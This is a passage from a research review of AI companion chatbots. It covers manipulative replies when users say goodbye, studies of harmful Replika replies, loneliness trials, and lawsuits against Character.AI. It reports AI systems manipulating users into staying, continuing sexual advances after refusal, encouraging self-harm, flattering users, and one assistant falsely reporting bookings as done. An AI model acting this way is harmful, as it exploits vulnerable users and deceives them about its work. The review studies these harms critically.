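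The fear-of-missing-out reply did not significantly worsen any of these measures, although people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. So the tactic that keeps people talking longest also provokes the least backlash. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at noticing this kind of manipulation. When they do notice an intention to manipulate, curiosity keeps fewer of them talking, according to De Freitas (2026), in a webinar summary also titled *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. These ratings are for a single message in an imaginary app, and real users might tire of such messages if they saw them every night. But on this evidence, market pressure would push companies to replace pleading with hints about what the user will miss, rather than with a plain goodbye.

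### Where the behavior comes from

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether these replies come from training for engagement, from developers' instructions or from side effects of fine-tuning. They also leave open whether the companies know how common the replies are.

Chai's training labels, which are based on user replies, should favor messages that keep users talking over goodbyes, yet Chai had the lowest share of manipulative replies among the five companion apps. This is only weak evidence against blaming the training, because the company may have changed its method between 2023 and the audit, but such labels clearly don't fully explain the manipulative replies.

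Personas are another possible source. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a character written as jealous will probably object when the user leaves. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Character.AI bot named "possessive boyfriend". It also suggests that language models pick up jealousy from online forums and from fiction, where lovers rarely part calmly. Companions can let people go, as Flourish does, but one app isn't enough to tell which of its differences from the others is responsible.

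### Harmful replies from Replika

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, looked beyond goodbyes for harmful replies of any kind. They collected 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 Replika users had posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023, mostly as screenshots. Two researchers coded 2,000 of them by hand to develop the categories, and GPT-4o labeled the rest. About 29% of the excerpts contained harmful behavior, which fell into six kinds:

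| Kind of harm | Share of harmful cases | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Unwanted sexual advances, acting out assaults or crimes |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Disregard, control, manipulation, "infidelity" |
| False information | 18.7% | Factual errors, misleading claims about being human |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Insults, prejudice |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Encouraging or making light of either |
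| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Claiming or appearing to spy on people |

The categories are more useful than the percentages, because the 29% is not the rate in everyday use. People post the exchanges that shocked or amused them, and some Replika users gave the bot imaginary guns and knives to see what it would do. GPT-4o may also have overcounted harm, since the human coders had found it in only 23% of their random sample.

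Zhang and colleagues also describe four roles the bot can play, depending on who starts the harmful behavior and whether the bot takes part in it. A perpetrator starts the behavior and carries it out, for instance by insulting the user. An instigator brings up something harmful and makes it look attractive, as when Replika volunteered that it had always thought smoking was cool. If the user starts the behavior, the bot is a facilitator when it joins in or helps, and an enabler when it approves or doesn't object. When asked how they would treat themselves the next day, one user answered "die", and Replika told them to be mindful and enjoy the moment.

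The last two roles fit a chatbot that has learned to agree with people. The other two need a different explanation, because the user hadn't asked for anything harmful. Replika continued its sexual advances after some users told it to stop, which is hard to explain as excessive agreeableness.

Disregard made up 13.2% of the harmful cases, more than control and manipulation combined (9.7%), so a drive for engagement does not explain most of the relational harm either. Replika did sometimes push for more of a user's time. When one user asked whether to leave work early, it said yes, because then they could spend more time together. But when a parent wrote that their daughter had been bullied, Replika remarked that it was Monday and time to get back to work. This looks like a weak language model failing to follow the conversation, and newer models should do it less. Their greater ability could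 also make them better at pressing users to stay.

### Replies to people in distress

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers more recent conversations, totaling about 47,000 turns. Users of Replika and Character.AI donated some of the conversations. The rest came from 110 people who talked once a week for four weeks with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which the researchers gave a memory of earlier sessions and very few instructions. GPT-4.1 isn't a companion product, so those conversations show what a general model does by default when people confide in it.

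A language model sorted each user message into one of five states, such as internal distress or asking for help, and each reply into one of seven types, such as advice, a follow-up question or agreement with a belief. The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning, a method that works backward from behavior to the rewards that would best explain it. For each system this gives a policy:

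π(a | s) ∝ exp Q(s, a)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of reply type a when the user is in state s. Q is the estimated value of that reply, including where the conversation tends to go next. If Q is one point higher for advice than for a question, the system gives advice about 2.7 times as often as it asks a question. The method describes a system as if it were pursuing these rewards, and doesn't show what the company trained it on. On average, the policies predicted new conversations about as well as simple counts did, so they can be read as frequencies.

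When users described internal distress, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely than Character.AI and 30 points more likely than Replika to give advice or other practical support. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. Character.AI had no typical reply, probably because the data combined many different characters. When users asked for help, all three most often gave practical support.

GPT-4.1 also changed over the four weeks. Its rate of follow-up questions to people in internal distress fell by about 8 points a week, or 25 points from the first week to the last. The share of replies that set limits, pushed back or referred the person elsewhere rose by about 4 points a week. Only 8% of this rise came from challenging what the person had said, and the rest came from setting limits and making referrals. The users' mix of states hardly changed, so the drift wasn't simply a response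 to different kinds of messages, and a safety test that uses single prompts would miss it.

Chu and colleagues conclude that no system keeps up its engagement with the most vulnerable people, but their evidence for a decline over time comes from GPT-4.1 alone. In exploratory comparisons, Replika asked people with high scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness more follow-up questions about internal distress than others. The study had only 47 Replika conversations, too few to conclude safely that Replika does or doesn't keep up its engagement with vulnerable people.

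It's also hard to say which reply is better. Chu and colleagues favor follow-up questions because they help people work through a problem instead of brooding on it. But if a company rewarded its chatbot for getting answers, the chatbot would also ask many questions, so counting Replika's questions can't show whether they help people or mainly keep them typing.

### Relationships with no natural endpoint

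A hook at the end of a chat delays one goodbye, but Knox and colleagues raise the larger problem of how a relationship with a companion chatbot is supposed to end. Human relationships end when people die, move away, quarrel or come to want different things. A chatbot doesn't age or move away, and the company has little reason to end a subscription that someone is still paying for.

The user therefore has to be the one to leave, and some feel they can't. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who realized that the chatbot's existence depended on their continuing to talk to it. Worried about what would happen to it if they could never return, the user had avoided it for about a day. Others describe guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion by deleting it or leaving it idle. Knox and colleagues hypothesize, but don't test, that such feelings reduce people's autonomy and take time and money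 from the rest of their lives.

One analysis of AI companions traces each trait back to possible causes and forward to possible harms. It counts a companion as harmful if someone is worse off with it than with no companion or with a more responsibly designed one. For clinginess, which it calls high attachment anxiety, the first possible cause it lists is optimization for engagement. For the lack of an endpoint to the relationship, it lists software's ability to last indefinitely, commercial incentives, short design cycles, users' immediate wishes and the absence of customs for ending such a relationship, but not optimization for engagement.

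This matters for whether companions are a distinct alignment problem. If Knox and colleagues are right, companions would still have no endpoint even if a company stopped optimizing for engagement. But designers could add one, which would make this a missing feature rather than a deep obstacle. Knox and colleagues suggest companions that need less attention over time, or whose story ends. Tamagotchi, the digital pets of the 1990s, had two kinds of ending. Neglected pets died, which upset children, but some well-kept ones grew up, found a partner and left home.

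Knox and colleagues concede that losing a friend or partner causes terrible suffering, and that it's unclear whether the endings of human relationships do less harm than an AI companion that never leaves.

### When a company changes or withdraws a companion

Many companions end when the company that runs them decides. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka, the company behind Replika, tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for users worldwide. Companions that had flirted the day before now answered "let's change the subject". Users described heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On March 24, Luka let people who had joined before February restore their old companions.

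In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) compared Replika community posts from before and after the update and found signs of mourning and worse mental health. They also surveyed 101 active users, who felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend. These users came from Replika forums, so they were probably more attached than most.

The researchers attribute this to users feeling they had lost the original companion, even though the app still worked. Earlier psychological research found that people judge whether someone is still the same person more by morality and personality than by memories. A companion could therefore remember every conversation and still seem like a stranger if it became cold. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) adds that an update may feel like a loss only if it changes several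 features by which the user recognizes the companion and the user can't reconcile the changes with their existing picture of it.

The same thing can happen with a product not sold as a companion. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's main interface. Knox and colleagues report that some of the many people who complained were mourning the old model. GPT-5 was an upgrade by OpenAI's usual measures, but those measures didn't cover what these users had valued.

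*Disrupted Companionship* (2026) followed Reddit communities through 19 such disruptions and measured expressions of anxiety, stress, depression, suicidal feelings, loneliness and grief in their posts. According to the summary in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal feelings rose immediately, and grief became more intense. Several reactions were worse when the change broke the relationship itself or when the company gave users little help with the transition. The study measured posts, and upset people post more, so it can't show how many users were harmed or for how long.

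A companion's developer has no agreed test of whether an updated bot is still the same friend, whereas an airline can check a new booking bot with the test it used for the old one. This also complicates the usual remedy of choosing a better measure. Zhang and colleagues found complaints about Replika's sexual advances from users who had never wanted them, including some who were underage. But other users had built a relationship around the feature, and removing it for everyone hurt them. Luka, Replika's developer, let people go back to the old version, but this helped those users only by restoring what the company had just removed for safety reasons.

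Knox and colleagues describe a more serious version of this conflict, which they call the empathic shutdown problem. Users might refuse to switch off a companion even if they believed it was dangerous. The usual worry is that an AI system with goals might resist being switched off, but a chatbot without goals could also be hard to shut down, because people attached to it would want to keep it running. Knox and colleagues cite an experiment by Horstmann and colleagues that provides some evidence for this. People were more likely to leave a small robot switched on if it objected to being turned off, and many said they had felt sorry for it.

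## What companion chatbots do to loneliness and wellbeing

People's attachment to companion chatbots would be less worrying if the chatbots left them happier or less lonely. Engagement figures don't measure this, so researchers have begun to ask users about the rest of their lives. They usually measure loneliness with a questionnaire about feelings such as being left out or lacking companionship. They often report effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely people's scores differ. Most effects are small. A drop of 0.1 SD moves someone from the 50th percentile to about the 46th.

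### A month of open-ended conversation

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a four-week trial in which 981 adults exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o. Participants had to talk to it for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation. One group could talk about anything. Another got a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, and the third got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

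In the revised version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report that none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. Open-ended conversation made people talk for longer, 6.0 minutes a day compared with 5.1 for personal topics and 4.9 for impersonal ones. Even the impersonal prompts didn't set a task that anyone could finish, so the trial compares free choice of topic with a set topic, a narrower question than whether a chatbot should have a task.

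The first version of the paper, from March 2025, did report that people given personal prompts ended up slightly lonelier than those with open-ended conversations, by 0.03 points on a scale from 1 to 4, but less dependent on the chatbot. That analysis adjusted for the time people spent with the chatbot, which is risky because the assigned condition itself changed this time. Someone who talks for six minutes about a set topic may be keener on chatbots than someone who talks that long when free to choose the topic, so the adjustment undoes part of the randomization.

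Participants chose how long to talk to the chatbot, averaging 5.3 minutes a day but ranging from 1 minute to nearly 28. Whatever their assigned condition, those who talked longer finished the month lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, and spent less time with other people.

Participants chose to spend those extra minutes, so this result doesn't show that they caused harm. People who are having a hard time may talk to a chatbot more (self-selection). Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't account for what happened to them afterward.

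Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people all start a month with a loneliness score of 2.0. During the month, 200 of them go through something like a breakup and rise to 3.0. Of these 200, 150 become heavy users, compared with 250 of the other 800. Suppose also that heavy use lowers each heavy user's score by 0.1. Heavy users still finish the month lonelier on average than light users, at 2.28 compared with 2.08, even though the chatbot helped every heavy user.

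The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Loneliness and socializing both fell slightly on average over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

### People who chose a chatbot for company

Surveys that follow people over time can at least show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. It surveyed them four times, four months apart, and 979 people completed all four surveys, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). At any one time, 26% to 30% of participants were using chatbots socially, which included asking for advice about life decisions.

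When people felt more emotionally isolated, they tended to use chatbots more four months later, and when they used chatbots more, they tended to feel more isolated four months later. But Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted feeling disconnected. Dunn explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that the broader measure is closer to measuring a stable self-image, which a new habit is less likely to change.

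This explanation is plausible, but it came after the results, and Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. They tracked events such as breakups and moves, but a slow falling-out with friends would not appear on such a list, and it could both lead someone to turn to a chatbot in spring and make them lonelier by summer.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), which was published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. Only 11.8% named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used words like "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their chatbot. Those who named companionship as their main reason scored about half a standard deviation lower on wellbeing than the others. The gap was wider among people who used the chatbots intensively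 or confided in them a lot.

More intensive use in general went with higher wellbeing, whereas Fang and colleagues found the opposite for minutes of use. But the Stanford team measured intensity with a scale adapted from Facebook research, and Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) says that the people who did well were those who felt proud of their use or found it meaningful. People who are proud of a hobby are probably happier than people ashamed of it, however many hours they spend on it.

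A single survey can't support the word "worsen" in that headline. People with fewer friends and relatives to turn to were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, and they already had lower wellbeing. The researchers found no evidence that using a chatbot for company weakened or strengthened the link between a small social network and low wellbeing.

The team went back to Character.AI users about a year later. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, report that how people used chatbots at the start didn't directly predict their later wellbeing. They did find an indirect link through time spent with other people, which they calculated by multiplying two associations. People whose chatbot use was 1 SD more intensive at the follow-up spent 0.17 SD less time with others in person, and each SD of time with others went with about 0.14 SD of wellbeing:

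−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

The association is tiny, and the chatbot may not have caused it. The team measured chatbot use, time with others and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so people may have turned to chatbots because they were seeing less of their friends. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered that survey.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), a study led by Aalto University, compared Replika users' Reddit posts with those of people who used general chatbots, people who used voice assistants, and people who didn't post about AI at all. It covered nearly 2,000 Replika users, from one year before each user first mentioned the app to one year after, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. Replika users' posts came to contain more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than the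 other groups' posts. Replika users also came to write more about relationships.

The university calls this one of the first causal studies of its kind, because the researchers matched users with similar people in the other groups. But the 18 companion users they interviewed often said they had turned to a companion during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship. Matching people on a year of old posts can't rule out that something bad happened just before they downloaded Replika, which would have made their posts sadder with or without the app.

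### Evidence that chatbots help

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, *Journal of Consumer Research*, 2026) is the main evidence that companion chatbots help. In it, a session with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. The chatbot had typing indicators, delayed its replies as a person would, and kept the last 40 messages in memory, according to Sasin's piece of the same title.

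The researchers also varied how the chatbot behaved. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* reports that a useless version had no effect on loneliness and a helpful but unemotional one had a small effect. A friendly, empathetic version worked best. These differences make it unlikely that people felt better merely because they had spent 15 minutes typing. People also expected less benefit than they got, so the result doesn't look like wishful thinking. Talking to the friendly chatbot every day for a week relieved people's loneliness throughout the week, though Sasin's summary says the relief was temporary unless they kept using it.

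Longer use gave a less encouraging result in a two-week trial with 296 first-semester students. Each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive bot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Their loneliness fell by about 9%, compared with 2% in each of the other two groups, as The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports.

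Sam did put students in a better mood than the journal did, and it expressed more empathy than the human partners. Lead author Ruo-Ning Li suggests that students lacked a chance to give something back to Sam, since they responded in kind more often when talking to a person. This would explain the results, but the researchers didn't vary reciprocity separately. Unlike Sam, a fellow student can also become somebody to sit with at lunch.

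### Chatbots that seek a relationship

It's possible to change how much a chatbot behaves like a companion while keeping everything else the same. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, did this with Llama 3.1, the open model that Meta's AI characters are also based on. They found a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to seeking a relationship, for example by joking, showing emotion, claiming to have had human experiences and taking an interest in the user. They then added some multiple of this direction while the model was running:

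h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's internal activation, v is the direction, and λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the chatbot was very warm, at −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it was unchanged. The researchers preferred this method to written instructions because it gave them finer control and users couldn't undo it through conversation.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the relationship-avoiding versions more engaging. They never rated the relationship-seeking versions as more helpful.

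Attachment, by contrast, increased. People felt sadder when conversations with relationship-seeking versions ended, and this difference grew over the month while their sense of being understood declined. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in the future. Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, and in this trial the two diverged. Companies that defend engagement as a sign of enjoyment assume that wanting and liking go together.

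After a month, the relationship-seeking versions had made no detectable difference to people's emotional health (0.00 SD, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) or to their social health, which covered loneliness and social connection (0.04 SD, −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough that the trial would probably have detected even a modest average benefit or harm.

Kirk and colleagues also classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that they wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that one more person fits this description for every 23 who get a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. "Dependency" is a strong word for this, because they inferred it from ratings of likeability and of sadness at the end of conversations. The sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot.

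The trial shows how training can go wrong without a success criterion. Developers usually collect preferences from single conversations, which overstate how much people will like a relationship-seeking chatbot a month later. Engagement and attachment peaked at a moderate dose of relationship-seeking (λ = 0.5). Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models and found that newer ones are more relationship-seeking. The median model from 2025 behaved like a chatbot set to λ = 0.28.

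### Compared with life without a chatbot

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, directly compared using a chatbot with carrying on as usual, which none of the trials above does. In France, they asked one group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, and the other group to live as before. The study had 12,365 participants, many more than the other trials (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*). The people who talked to AI enjoyed the conversations, but they became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the other group, and ate more dinners alone.

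This is the clearest evidence of harm, though it concerns people who were asked to confide in a chatbot every day, whether or not they wanted to. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations may prolong brooding. If so, part of the harm could come from dwelling on personal matters daily, and keeping a diary might do the same. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that people assigned to emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 SD) than people who discussed British policy debates with the same chatbots.

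Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, with a browser extension blocking the sites. The two-week group's loneliness fell by 0.10 SD relative to the one-day group, and they met more people in person. Two weeks after the break, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 SD. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or broader wellbeing.

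These people mostly used ChatGPT for tasks. More than 84% said productivity was their most frequent use, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that during the break they had asked colleagues or relatives for help they would otherwise have got from AI. So ChatGPT may have done every task correctly and still have replaced contact with other people, such as a phone call to somebody's mother about a recipe. This suggests that a clear success criterion for each task doesn't prevent this kind of harm, and that the harm isn't limited to systems without a task.

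The result needs confirming. Zhao and colleagues planned their sample to detect effects of at least 0.3 SD, three times the effect they found. Participants also knew which group they were in, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group.

Flattery from chatbots may add to the problem by making time with friends feel like more effort. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment in which users of a sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real social interactions and almost as likely to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. When people could choose a style of chatbot, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

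### Why the results differ

The comparison group explains much of the apparent disagreement among the randomized trials:

| Trial | Length | Chatbot use compared with | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues | 15 minutes | Talking to a person | Similar relief |
| UBC | 2 weeks | Texting another student | Less relief |
| UBC | 2 weeks | Writing in a journal | No difference |
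| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other topics and voices | No difference found |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | A colder chatbot | No difference found |
| Fréget and colleagues | 4 weeks | Usual life | Lonelier |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | Giving up AI | Lonelier |

Trials that compare one kind of chatbot conversation with another over several weeks find little difference between them. The two trials that compare AI use with less or no use both find more loneliness among people who use it more. This fits the idea that chatbots do harm mainly by replacing time with other people, since a warm chatbot and a cold one take up the same amount of time.

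A chatbot can comfort people in the moment without helping them a month later, so results also depend on when a study measures them. De Freitas and his colleagues measured how people felt just after a conversation, and later trials also found that chatbots improve mood in the moment. But Sam cheered students up without making them less lonely two weeks later, and the lift in mood that Kirk and colleagues measured shrank over the month.

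People's existing relationships probably matter too, but this is where the evidence is weakest. A chatbot can't displace time with other people for someone who has none. Elizabeth Dunn, who worked on both the student trial and the 12-month survey, says it's still unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people. She told the Association for Psychological Science that she thinks of chatbots as potato chips, which are fine for someone who is starving and has nothing else but shouldn't replace better food. Osmonbekov mentions a New York program in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. This before-and-after drop is hard to interpret because people who sign up when they feel especially lonely often feel better later anyway.

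Most of the trials also recruited people who hadn't sought out a companion. The surveys cover people who had, but they can't separate cause from effect. Researchers could combine the strengths of both by paying committed Replika users to stop for a few weeks, as Zhao and colleagues did with ChatGPT. Such a trial would be hard to run ethically, given how users grieved when Replika changed its companions in 2023. That grief would also make the companion look beneficial at first, because people who had just lost it would feel worse than those who still had it.

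### Could wellbeing be the missing criterion?

If companies can measure whether users become less lonely, they might judge a companion chatbot by that instead of by engagement. Wellbeing is much closer to what people want from a friend than the number of messages they send. But wellbeing is hard to use as a training signal. Fang and colleagues collected more than 300 messages for every participant but only one final loneliness score, so they couldn't tell from the score which messages helped. Chai, by contrast, could label every reply by whether the user answered it.

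Wellbeing works better as a test of a finished version, although small effects need large trials. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 16/d²

Detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations (SD) takes about 180 people per group, and detecting one of 0.1 SD takes about 1,600. Measuring people's loneliness beforehand reduces the number needed, because most people's scores don't change much in a month. For a company with millions of users, the main obstacles are running the test for long enough and getting people to keep answering questions even after they've deleted the app. Meta tested each new version of its characters for seven days. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that a week is too short, since the appeal of a relationship-seeking chatbot was still fading after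 that.

Companies would also have to decide what to measure. Folk and Dunn got different answers from two measures of loneliness, and Zhao and colleagues found a change in loneliness but not in broader wellbeing. Questionnaire scores are also only a proxy for how people are doing. A chatbot trained to raise those scores might learn to persuade people that they're doing well, as Williams and colleagues' assistant learned to tell users falsely that their trips were booked.

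Not everyone uses these products to feel better. Many Character.AI users want an entertaining story, so it is more reasonable to expect that a companion won't leave people worse off than they would have been without it than to expect it to reduce loneliness. Trials can test this. The narrow intervals in Kirk and colleagues' trial show that about 2,000 people can be enough to rule out all but a small average harm, at least when the comparison is with another chatbot.

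Even serious harm to a few people may barely change the average. If a companion lowered the wellbeing of 2% of its users by one standard deviation (SD) and didn't affect anyone else, the average would fall by only 0.02 SD. By the same formula, a trial would need about 40,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a drop that small.

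## Deaths, lawsuits and laws involving companion apps

Most lawsuits over chatbots concern the few people who may have suffered serious harm. Courts have said little about whether the chatbots were to blame. No court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by October 25, 2026, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a list of cases that an app maker compiled from court dockets and the websites of state attorneys general. In a suit against Character.AI, the court ruled in detail on which of a companion's faults a family can sue over, but the parties settled before anyone tested the facts.

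### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, in federal court in Florida on October 22, 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February at 14. She also sued Google, its parent company Alphabet, and Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas).

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) summarized her account in its ruling. Sewell began using the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters based on the series *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were sexual, and one character asked him to stay faithful to it. Within a few months he had withdrawn to his bedroom, quit his basketball team and written in a journal that he couldn't go a day without the character. A therapist who didn't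 know about the app blamed his problems on social media. He exchanged messages with the character shortly before he died.

Garcia blamed the company's design of the app. She alleged that it didn't check users' ages and that its characters stuttered, displayed typing dots and often insisted they were real people, with some presenting themselves as licensed therapists. She also alleged that Google knew of the dangers because its own researchers had studied them in LaMDA, a chatbot the two founders had developed there. Google had refused to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies.

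The companies asked the judge to dismiss the case. Their main defense was that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a character's messages as speech that users have a right to receive, like the lines of a video game character. They also argued that Character.AI is a service, not a product, and that they had no special relationship with Sewell that would oblige them to protect him. Google added that it had not made or distributed the app, and had only invested in the company and sold it computing services. AEI's *free speech or culpable conduct when role playing chatbots allegedly harm minors* describes "a mountain of case-law precedent" for dismissing, on free-speech grounds, claims that blame media companies for what their audiences did.

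Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead in May 2025. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's account is true and decide only whether it would support a claim, so she made no finding about what caused Sewell's death. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress because the alleged conduct involved no physical contact and was aimed at Sewell, not his mother. She also dropped Alphabet from the case, as Garcia had wished. But she found that, on Garcia's account, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk, so they had a duty to reduce it.

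Conway accepted that the company could make free speech arguments on behalf of its users. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model should count. She drew on a Supreme Court opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about content moderation. Under Barrett's reasoning, an algorithm written to remove posts that take a certain position carries out a human choice, but it's less clear that any person has chosen what to exclude when a company tells a language model to remove whatever is hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case.

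Conway's doubt comes from the way companions work. A user writes a short description of a character, the company trains the model, and nobody chooses the character's words in a given conversation. The best reply is probably that readers can have a right to a story even if no person wrote it. The free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis "cursory" on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one could give plaintiffs false hope. The settlement left the question open.

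### Defects in the app and ideas expressed in it

In Florida, people can sue over a defective product without showing that its maker was careless. But courts generally don't treat ideas, words or pictures as products. Other courts had rejected such claims over a video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing and over *Dungeons & Dragons* books. A Florida court had, however, allowed a product claim against Lyft by a person hit by a Lyft driver, because the claim was that the app's design had distracted the driver, not that ideas in the app had caused the crash.

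Conway found that Garcia's case included complaints about both content and design. The content complaints were about the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide. Garcia also objected to design choices, including the missing age checks, the lack of any way to report a character or exclude indecent material, and the characters' human mannerisms. Conway ruled that Character.AI was a product insofar as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app". She also reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of the alleged defects, so Garcia could rely on the design complaints even if the messages themselves did the harm.

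The distinction lets a court judge a companion app without deciding what a good companion is, because anyone can find out whether the app checks ages.

The distinction between design and expression works less well for behavior that the model has learned. Conway lists human mannerisms among the design complaints, but a mannerism can also be expression, as when a novelist makes a nervous character stutter. When a companion answers a goodbye with "before you go, I want to say one more thing", that sentence is expression too. But if the sentence became common because a training rule rewards replies from users, the rule is a design choice, and a lawyer would presumably sue over it. To show that the rule is defective, the lawyer would have to say how a properly designed companion answers a goodbye, and the industry has no agreed standard for that.

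### The settlement

On January 7, 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to court documents reported by the television station KEYT. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court closed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case.

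Finalizing the settlement took much longer. Moen, who read the dockets, writes that a California probate court approved a "global settlement" with numerous claimants in July, and that a referee approved the individual agreements on October 11. On October 15 Garcia dismissed her case with prejudice, so she can't bring it again. The terms are not on the docket.

Companies sometimes settle to avoid the cost of a trial, and a settlement isn't an admission of fault. It also ends discovery, when each side has to hand over documents. Discovery might have shown what Character.AI trained its model to do and what the company knew about children using it, which Conway's ruling and the settlement don't show.

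### Kentucky's complaint

Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026 and in October revealed passages of the complaint that had been blacked out. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) summarizes them from a Reuters report. The state alleges that in 2025 some of the company's chatbots encouraged users to starve or injure themselves, and that one insulted a user who was worried about their weight. In March 2025 a user emailed the company's help center to report hostile replies. The complaint doesn't give the users' ages but says some were children.

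These are allegations too, and the circumstances of the conversations are unclear. Oberoi tried to get similar replies from Character.AI and couldn't. But he tested it after the company had added safeguards and stopped minors from having open-ended chats, so his test is weak evidence of how the chatbots behaved in 2025.

If the quotations are accurate, they resemble the insults Zhang and colleagues found in Replika's conversations, and they seem more likely to come from a cruel persona or abusive training data than from training for engagement.

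The complaint also counts against one argument for treating companions as a distinct problem, that nobody has agreed on what failure would be for a friend. People agree that a friend shouldn't tell somebody with a poor body image to stop eating, even if they disagree about whether a friend should say "You're leaving already?", so a developer can test for the first without defining success.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

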